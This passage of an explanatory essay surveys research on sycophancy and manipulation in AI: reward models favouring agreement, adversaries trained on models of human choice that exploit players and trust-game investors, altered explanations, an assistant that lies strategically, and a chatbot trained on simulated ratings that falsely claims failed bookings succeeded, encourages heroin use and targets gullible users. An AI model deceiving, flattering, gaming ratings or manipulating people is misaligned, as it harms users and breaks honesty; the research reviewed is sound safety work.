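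They suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder even when they know it is wrong, or may share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, so they conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent annotators. They haven't tested this. If they are right, feedback from a product's users carries more of the bias than feedback from paid annotators.

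### Whether real ratings favour agreement

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere ran an early test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They took 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from those features. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

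Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared ways of answering someone who held one. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually did better, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the people who held the misconceptions, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, so this part of the study tests whether false arguments convince people more than it tests flattery. The researchers had also picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so these answers were exceptional.

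Newer evidence suggests that the bias is smaller and varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

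Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. For invalid moral claims, which are a better test, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and slightly negative in Community Alignment. So a general human preference for being agreed with doesn't show up in every dataset. The setting and the instructions seem to matter a lot. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when ratings reward agreement for good reasons, they could teach a model the cruder lesson that agreement earns high ratings.

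Raters' bias may also be narrower than a preference for agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### Raters who defend choices they didn't make

The derivation assumes that raters have fixed preferences and that their ratings reflect them. Psychologists have reasons to doubt this. In a well-known experiment, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice the switch, an effect called choice blindness, and many explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

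For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of AI responses from the hh-rlhf dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the response the participant had selected, and Wu asked for a written justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice. The page did not show the two responses side by side again.

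Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment undermines the use of written justifications to check ratings, because people can give fluent reasons for a preference they never had. The 91% is not an error rate for ratings, since the original choices may have been sensible and nobody swaps responses in ordinary data collection. Wu counted a detection only if the participant explicitly said that the response was not the one they had chosen, so some may have noticed a swap but not said so. Across the whole study, including a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

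Unstable preferences also differ from biased ones. If fewer than half the labels flip at random, the flips weaken a bias but don't create or reverse one. When raters prefer one kind of response at a rate of $P$ and a fraction $s$ of labels flips, the recorded preference is $(1-2s)P+s$. With 20% of labels flipped, an 80% preference for flattery shrinks to 68%, and the flattering response's lead in reward nearly halves.

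Noisy labels can introduce other biases. Wu trained reward models on hh-rlhf with some labels deliberately swapped. Swapping 16% of them halved the average reward margin between preferred and rejected responses in a small model, while halving it in a larger model took 33%. Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were wrong. The correlation between the small model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. When Wu swapped half the labels, best-of-$N$ selection did no better than picking at random, but the reward model's own score kept rising with $N$, which would have misled a developer who watched only that score.

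### Testing the amplification

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing responses higher than correcting ones. They used factual questions to which the user adds a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

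They then drew responses from a separate model and applied best-of-$N$. As $N$ grew, the model agreed more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. The model also agreed more often overall after RLHF than before.

This supports the sign prediction, but the 30–40% figure is less reliable. The researchers generated the two kinds of response by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the responses may also differ in length and tone, which are known to affect reward models' scores. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct. One of the three randomly chosen examples in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour. The figure also means that corrections scored higher on most prompts, where the theory predicts that training makes a model less sycophantic.

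Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the effect during training, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. For each value, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that rewarded the value and one with a judge that rewarded its opposite. Another AI model wrote the rubric for supportiveness, which favoured responses that "validate their views".

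After 10 training steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This growth with optimisation pressure fits the theory, but the gap stayed modest even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

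### The agreement penalty and its limits

If the problem is that the reward favours agreement, one can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues replace $r$ with $r-\lambda$ for responses that agree with a false belief and leave every other reward alone. The right size for the penalty is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. The penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, which is $m_0/m_1$, so the two factors cancel. In the first illustration, $\lambda$ is 1 and agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalized policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the base model. In that sense, it preserves as much as possible of what RLHF teaches.

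In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the classifier's output from the reward, which reduced sycophancy in several open models.

The penalty requires a detector that reliably identifies when a user holds a false belief and when a response endorses it. This is difficult because people often imply beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a belief by leaving something out. Once training optimises against the detector, it will also favour responses that the detector misses. A penalty that varies from prompt to prompt would take a lot of computation, and a single penalty for all prompts holds agreement steady only on average.

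Even with a perfect detector, the penalty only keeps agreement at the base model's level, which may already be too high. It also subtracts the same amount from every agreeing response, so it doesn't change which of them training favours. Suppose 1% of agreeing responses are exceptionally persuasive and get a reward of 5, while the rest get 1. At $\beta=2$, the persuasive ones make up 97% of agreeing responses after training, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, the model would mislead people no more often than before training, but it would be far more convincing when it did.

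### What the derivation leaves out

The mathematics describes a limit that real training only approaches. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training can't reinforce a reply that never appears in its samples. Optimisation can also be less smooth than the formula implies. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that without a term that keeps the policy spread out, a tiny change in reward can abruptly switch the best policy between nearly tied responses.

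Most sycophancy may also begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of their training. After learning from example conversations, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The factor $p(1-p)$ may be part of the reason, since a model that already agrees 92% of the time, as one did on one test, has little room to agree more.

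Whether later training causes sycophancy seems to depend on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models fresh from pretraining already shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and more so if that person was a professor. But they mostly kept their own answer when the user objected to it, while every version with later training gave way more often. That includes versions trained only on example conversations, so training for approval can't be the whole explanation for this habit either.

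Finally, the derivation is about agreement with false beliefs. The covariance formula holds for any behaviour that can be scored, so it would also apply to false confidence or guilt-tripping, but nobody has measured the reward gaps for those in this way. The formula also treats the reward as fixed while the policy changes. It therefore doesn't account for a chatbot that changes the ratings themselves by making a user lonelier or more dependent, and so easier to please next week.

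## An adversary trained on a model of human choice

The mathematics of RLHF describes what training does once the reward favours exploitation, but not how a system would find weaknesses in people. One way is to use a behaviour model, which is fitted to human data and predicts what a person will choose, believe or approve next. If its predictions are good enough, a second AI system can practise on it, where mistakes have almost no consequences, and then use what it has learned on real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a system and tried it on more than 600 people.

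### Two options with equal rewards

Their main experiment uses a game from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A player chooses 100 times between two options, shown as squares on a screen. Before each choice, a schedule determines whether each option carries a reward, worth one cent. After the choice, a smiley or sad face shows the player the outcome for the chosen option only. Each option must carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. Within that limit, the schedule's designer tries to make the player choose one option, the target, as often as possible.

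Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare psychological intuition with quantitative models. Someone relying on intuition might expect first impressions to matter, and so put all the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. With a model of the player, a computer can instead search through the roughly $6\times10^{46}$ possible schedules. They simulated a player that uses Q-learning, a standard formula for estimating each option's value from past rewards, and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This player chose the target 55% of the time under the intuitive schedule and 64% under one optimised by computer. A neural network that adjusted the rewards to the player's choices during the game raised this to 70%. But schedules optimised for a different model of the player achieved only 52–53%, barely above chance.

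### Training the adversary

Real people don't follow a known formula, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a model to predict their choices. They used data from 484 people who had played the game under ordinary schedules, and fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. On each trial the network takes in the last choice and its outcome, updates its memory and gives each option a probability. Fitting adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

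The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning. On each trial the adversary receives the first network's memory and predictions, the trial number and how many rewards it has already used. It can then reward the target, the other option, both or neither. It scores a point whenever the simulated player picks the target, and training maximises its points over the whole game, so it can learn to save rewards for later. Training it directly on people would have been impractical because it needs a huge number of games.

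Finally, 157 new people recruited online played against the adversary. The first network now updated its memory from each person's choices instead of making its own, and the adversary used that memory to set the next rewards. Participants picked the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for simulated players and the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

About three-quarters of the simulated effect therefore carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the rest may have been lost because the people they tested differed from those who supplied the data. They also note that an adversary can push the behaviour model into situations its data never covered, where its predictions are poor. Some of the adversary's success in simulation may come from exploiting these errors, much as a policy can exploit the gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$. The researchers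 kept their networks small partly to avoid this.

The procedure closely resembles RLHF, with the behaviour model in place of the reward model. However, Dezfouli and colleagues chose the outcome the adversary was trained to steer people towards, while RLHF rewards approval. Their experiment therefore tests whether a learned model of people is good enough to steer them, but not whether approval training would lead a system to do so.

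### How the adversary timed the rewards

The adversary tends to place the target's rewards on trials where the player is likely to choose the target, and the other option's rewards on trials where the player is unlikely to choose it. If the timing of rewards were unrelated to the player's choices, each option would give a reward about a quarter of the times the player picked it.

In one simulated game against the human-trained network, the adversary opens with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the player has settled on the target, the adversary assigns the other option's rewards while the player isn't choosing it, so they go unseen. It rewards the target only intermittently, which is enough to keep the player there and saves rewards for later. If the player switches to the other option, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often. In another simulation, the player tends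 to try the other option, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary learns to put a reward on the other option immediately after each failed attempt, when the player is about to return to the target.

Suppose a player picks the target 70 times and finds 22 of its rewards, then picks the other option 30 times and finds three. The player has seen the target give a reward 31% of the time and the other option 10%, so it is sensible to prefer the target. The technique resembles deception by true statements, because every smiley and sad face was accurate but the adversary chose which facts the player would see.

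The adversary's success also depended on being trained for the kind of player it faced. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning players, which chose the target about 73% of the time. They then swapped the two adversaries in simulation. Q-learning players chose the target only 55.2% of the time against the adversary trained for humans, and the network trained on human choices chose it 58.1% of the time against the adversary trained for Q-learning players.

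A rule written by hand also steered people this well. Dan and Loewenstein had launched a competition to design the best schedule, and its organisers later tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one entry, RaCaS, which rewards the target at regular, gradually lengthening intervals and suspends the pattern when the player picks the other option. According to *Behind RaCaS*, its designers' account, people chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the trained adversary.

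The designers say RaCaS beat every other entry, but the organisers' report, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), found that an approach based on quantitative models was the most successful. Whichever is right, a person with a good idea could do about as well as the adversary in this game. But training the adversary didn't require anyone to have that idea, and the same method could be applied to quite different tasks.

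### Inducing mistakes and exploiting trust

The second task tested people's ability to stop themselves from acting. On each of 350 trials, participants had to press the space bar if they saw a "go" signal, such as an orange circle, and do nothing if they saw a "no-go" signal, such as a blue triangle. One trial in ten was a no-go trial. The adversary controlled only the timing of the no-go trials, and it received no information about how a particular person was doing.

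Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the behaviour model to 770 people who had seen the signals in random order. A new group of 139 people then made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's ordering, compared with 9.5 with a random one. These averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, so they describe fairly attentive participants. The adversary put more of the no-go trials late in the task, when people in the original data were more likely to slip, but spread them out because a tight cluster would probably have kept people alert. The effect is small, but the adversary produced it using only average behaviour, without any personal data.

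The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. The behaviour model was built from data on 232 people who had received random repayments.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. The adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Nobody programmed it to win people's trust and then exploit it. It learned that strategy because its goal was to maximize earnings and people in the data invested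 more after a good repayment.

A second adversary, tested on 155 people, was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It also built trust with high early repayments when investments were low, but later it repaid in proportion to what people invested. The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments or with the selfish adversary. The two adversaries were trained on the same behaviour model and differed only in their objective.

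### Altered explanations

In these games the adversary controlled events, whereas a chatbot mostly influences people through what it tells them. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied a situation closer to a chatbot's. Participants made yes-or-no judgements in one of four tasks, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a piece of text was toxic. An AI gave them a recommendation and an explanation, which scored how much each feature of the case had supposedly contributed to the recommendation.

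Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of 272 people across the four tasks. It predicted decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy, depending on the task. They then took random explanation scores and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. A penalty discouraged scores that contradicted the AI's recommendation. The method needed no access to the AI that made the recommendation, so the finished explanation did not necessarily reflect how that AI had reached its recommendation.

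Li and Yin altered the explanations that accompanied an AI's predictions to push people towards unfair decisions, such as predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Everyone in a task received the same predictions, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing false positive and false negative rates between groups. In the tasks on reoffending and income, false positive rates were significantly more unequal among participants who saw altered explanations than among those who saw two standard types of explanation. In a task on biased text, the same was true of false negative rates. The result for toxic text was only marginally significant.

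Participants generally found the altered explanations as transparent and useful as the standard ones. One exception was the toxicity task, where they trusted the AI less than people who received one of the standard types. *When AI Persuades* (2026) similarly found that persuasive explanations for wrong AI outputs did not substantially reduce users' trust scores. But each of Li and Yin's participants saw only one type of explanation, so they would have had difficulty spotting an altered one without another to compare it with.

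The study also didn't include explanations that a person had exaggerated by hand, so it can't establish how much of the effect came from the behaviour model and how much would have come from any misleading explanation that pointed in the intended direction. When Li and Yin altered explanations to steer participants toward decisions that were likely to be correct, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. Participants didn't rate those explanations differently either.

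### An assistant that lied at the right moment

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared a behaviour model learned from data with one built by hand. Twenty-five teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round the players answered on their own, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and then divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The players then learned the correct answer, so they could adjust their trust.

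For the first ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. The students didn't know that it could choose to lie in the last 15. The researchers allowed it only one kind of lie, which was to side with the team's most accurate player so far when that player was wrong. It used a behaviour model to decide when to lie. Each lie could lower the team's score but also risked losing the trust that made later lies effective.

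For 12 teams, the assistant used a cognitive model in which trust depends on the number of right and wrong answers the players have observed. For the other 13, it used a neural network fitted to the points that players had assigned, with a memory of the last five rounds. The assistant with the neural network significantly reduced its teams' average score (p < 0.01) and did significantly more damage than the one with the cognitive model (p < 0.05). The drop under the cognitive model was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Teams gradually gave fewer points to the assistant's answers, but only after it had lowered their scores considerably.

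The two assistants differed in their planning and rewards as well as their models of trust, so the result is only suggestive evidence that learned models are more dangerous. One looked five rounds ahead and tried to minimise the team's score. The other planned to the end of the game, and its reward included an extra term to make up for its weaker model. No team had an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, so tiredness could also explain part of the drop. Musaffar and colleagues also replayed the games to several language models, which divided the points in the players' place. The attack lowered their scores too, so replacing the human judge with an AI judge would not have solved the problem.

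### How far behaviour models reach

Each of these behaviour models covers a single task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one that covers almost any psychology experiment that can be written down. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, with 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices, and trained Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B further on them. They trained it to predict only the parts of the text that recorded people's responses. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far.

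Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, then on experiments that differed from those in the training data. They report its fit as log-likelihoods. The table converts these into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
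|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Two-option task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Figures can be compared only within a row, because some tasks are much harder to predict than others. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had one. It also predicted people well in six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. A single model can therefore predict choices across many tasks, including some new to it, although its advantage is fairly modest in most rows.

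Predicting someone's next choice is easier than imitating them for a whole session. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a game in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that expects people to repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, but it may never switch when it plays the game itself. When Centaur played, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the old option throughout. Plain Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more like the simulated learner used as the standard.

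In a second game, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had found human-like scores and exploration in the same game, so whether Centaur appears to play like people depends partly on which statistic one checks. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both predicting and imitating people.

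This weakness matters for manipulation because an adversary practises on whole simulated sessions. If the simulated people never react when the rewards move, the adversary will learn that it can stop rewarding people and keep their loyalty, whereas real people would leave. Simulated participants can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran experiments with 25 participants at a time, all simulated by Centaur, and developed theories of choice from the results. Some of these theories also generalised to experiments with humans. The full run took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and an attacker could run experiments with as little computing.

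### Predicting choices without understanding minds

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur can't lead to a unified theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) add in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on one of the tasks central to the claims made for it, with only a description of the task and no training on human choices.

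These are strong objections to Centaur as a theory, but they provide little reassurance about exploitation, because an adversary can use a model that predicts people's choices without explaining them. The networks in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments had only ten memory cells for the two-option game and three for the trust game. The three-cell network can hardly be said to understand trust, yet it predicted investors well enough for the adversary to take advantage of them.

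To exploit people, an adversary needs to predict how they will respond to its own actions. A model can be accurate without predicting this. For example, a model that has only learned that people tend to repeat their choices will predict many of them correctly, but it won't show an adversary how to change them.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, give some reason to suspect that Centaur has this problem. They took the four tasks where Centaur fits people's choices best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it did better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and doesn't really understand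 the instructions. A model that makes nearly the same prediction regardless of the instructions would poorly predict how different wording affects people.

The results don't quite show that. The text did influence Centaur, which predicted significantly better with the original than with any of the altered versions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the tests covered only four tasks and didn't refute the wider programme, but did shift the burden of proof. A direct test would change something in an experiment, have Centaur predict how people's choices would shift, and check the prediction on new participants.

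Understanding why people choose as they do may become more useful when a situation is unlike anything in the data. Someone who knows why investors respond to generous repayments could guess how they would respond to an apology, which the trust game never offered, but a network fitted only to repayments could not. The model in Cotra's scenario has learned a great deal about its raters' psychology, so it would be harder to contain than the adversaries in these experiments.

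### From laboratory games to conversation

The two-option game gives an adversary four possible moves per trial, and the trust game five. A chatbot that writes 20 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ possible replies. Almost all are nonsense, which a language model mostly avoids, but the number of sensible replies is still enormous. Each may affect people differently, and a behaviour model can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them. Poor predictions in unfamiliar situations are therefore likely to be a bigger problem in conversation.

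A chatbot also gets less clear feedback than the adversary in the games, which learned within seconds whether each move had worked. After trying to change someone's mind, a chatbot receives only their next message, which may be polite agreement. The effects on their beliefs or actions may appear weeks later, if at all. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on quick, definite answers about who was right. Researchers have since trained models that predict belief change in conversation, but beliefs are harder to record than button presses.

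The adversaries controlled nearly everything relevant that happened to the participants, who were playing for very little money and had no reason to suspect anything. The participants couldn't look up the reward schedule or ask a friend whether the trustee was reliable. Users of a chatbot, by contrast, can check its claims elsewhere, and they often already have firm opinions and something real to lose.

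Other differences favour the chatbot. It can ask people about their worries and remember the answers, while the adversary in the two-option game had only a record of left and right choices. It can also talk to the same person for months, whereas the selfish trustee had ten rounds to win an investor's trust and exploit it. And companies that run chatbots can collect far more data than the 484 games used to build the first adversary, including the ratings users give after each reply.

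## Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

The adversaries in the laboratory games exploited people because this helped them achieve the goals researchers had given them, such as earning money. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot trained on user ratings would also learn to manipulate people, even though its goal of giving replies that people like sounds harmless. A revised version appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and the researchers discussed the results in a blog post with the same title.

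They thought it would be unethical to give real users a chatbot they suspected of being harmful, so language models played the users.

### The training loop

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held thousands of conversations, each starting from a different opening.
2. A second language model, told to put itself in the user's place, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
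3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest dropped out.
4. An update made replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot.

The update in step 4 used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). Standard RLHF needs a rater to compare two replies to the same prompt, but users of a real product usually see one reply and either press a button or don't. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. It raises the probability of good replies relative to a reference copy of the model and lowers that of bad ones, and the effect shrinks as the model moves further from the copy. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the formula.

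The simulated ratings were smoother than a real user's would be, because the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the rating model gave it. For example, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 became 7.2. The researchers trained until ratings stopped rising and then examined the version with the highest ratings, which is the one a developer would probably release.

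Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 conversation openings across 28 scenarios. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the raters, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini replaced it because its responses were too unrealistic. GPT-4o-mini also judged most of the harmful behaviour.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

In the first set of experiments, every simulated user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval.

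| Setting | What the user brings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to give in to a harmful habit | Almost no harmful replies | Encourages the habit and leaves out its dangers |
| Booking help | A request for a booking, which always fails out of the user's sight | Almost no deception | Claims success or talks the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky actions | Doubts about whether to try something harmful | Some problematic conversations | Users take the harmful action far more often |
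| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Already quite sycophantic | Agrees with even the most extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, the trained chatbot told a chef that taking a small dose of heroin was a great idea. The chef had promised to stay off the drug after an overdose, but was nervous about a food critic's visit and had asked whether a small dose might help.

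In the booking setting, the user can't see the reservation system's errors. One user asked for an anniversary table at a rooftop restaurant. The system returned an error, along with an instruction not to give false information. The trained chatbot told the user that it had booked the table. In other conversations it ignored the failed attempt and asked for more details, or raised doubts about the trip. Users tended to rate a reply badly if it admitted the error, so the chatbot could get a better rating by avoiding the admission, whether or not it lied.

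In the advice setting, the chatbot could earn a higher rating by changing what the user did. When a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection, the chatbot encouraged the patient to take a break. Another model then estimated how likely the patient was to do so, and the conversation continued based on that estimate. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful, and the chatbot celebrated. The researchers had arranged for users who took the harmful action to enjoy it, which could raise their later ratings. They admit that this is unrealistic. Still, the chatbot's first reply changed the person who rated its second, an effect that the mathematics of RLHF leaves out.

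Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This was not obvious in advance, because the chatbot started with safety training that opposed the best-rated behaviour and could discover better-rated replies only by random sampling. One would expect selection to produce this gradual growth, since a slightly more indulgent reply earns a slightly better rating and becomes the starting point for the next round.

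The result held for more than one model and training method. Three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, although the researchers had tuned the training less carefully for them. A simpler method, in which the chatbot only learns to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but was slower and less reliable. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably more harmful than training on one or two exchanges did. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about manipulation that takes weeks.

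### Targeting a small minority

Few people in therapy would reward a chatbot for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful wishes, while the others preferred replies that were compassionate but set boundaries.

The chatbot could tell gameable users from the others by using a short profile of each user, which stood in for the notes that some chatbots keep about their users. Each profile listed the user's age, job, problem and character traits. Claude wrote the traits, which implied that the gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

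When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully towards them and appropriately towards everyone else. According to the blog post, the chatbot showed gameable users almost as much harmful behaviour when they were a small share of the population as when they were a large one.

The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Both versions have the same history and send the chatbot the same message. One Mateo is receptive to feedback and willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the chatbot praises his courage and suggests looking into those causes. The other is suggestible and believes the chatbot is never wrong. The same chatbot tells him that his staff and family are weak, that he should shout at them more, and that his wife should be more submissive.

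### Why average ratings don't protect the few

One might expect the 98% to outvote the 2%. They would if the chatbot had to treat everyone alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate the two kinds of reply like this:

| | Honest reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user | 5 | 8 |
| Other user | 7 | 2 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 6.96, and one that is harmful to everyone averages 2.12. A chatbot that is harmful only to gameable users scores highest, with an average of 7.02.

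Under the RLHF objective, the best way for the chatbot to treat gameable users doesn't depend on what share of users they are. The objective averages the reward, minus the drift penalty, over all prompts, and a prompt includes whatever the chatbot knows about the user. A sufficiently flexible policy can find the best answer to each prompt separately, however rare the prompt is, so other users' ratings don't affect how it treats the gameable ones. KTO doesn't maximise exactly this objective, but the experiment came out as the objective suggests.

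Rarity matters in another way for a real network, which can't learn about each prompt separately and needs enough examples to pick up the pattern. The researchers argue in the blog post that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. If they are right, a larger product is more exposed to the problem, because 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000 examples.

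The argument also assumes that the chatbot can reliably recognise gameable users. Suppose it has only a hint, and users who give that hint are gameable with probability $c$. In the example, the harmful reply then beats the honest one by $3c-5(1-c)$, which is positive only if $c$ is above 62.5%. To reach that threshold, the hint has to be about 1.7 times as common among gameable users as among the others if half of all users are gameable, and about 82 times as common if 2% are. A small minority is therefore safe from targeting unless something marks it out very clearly. The character traits in the 2% experiment marked it out this clearly because Claude was asked to write them that way.

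### Other cues the chatbot used

Williams and colleagues worried that describing someone as gullible in a profile came too close to telling the chatbot whom to exploit, so they ran four more versions of therapy talk in which half of the users were gameable.

In one version, the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. This suggests that a chatbot can learn targeting from a correlation between ratings and a word in the profile, without any insight into who is vulnerable. A chatbot that understood people well might still make better guesses about new users.

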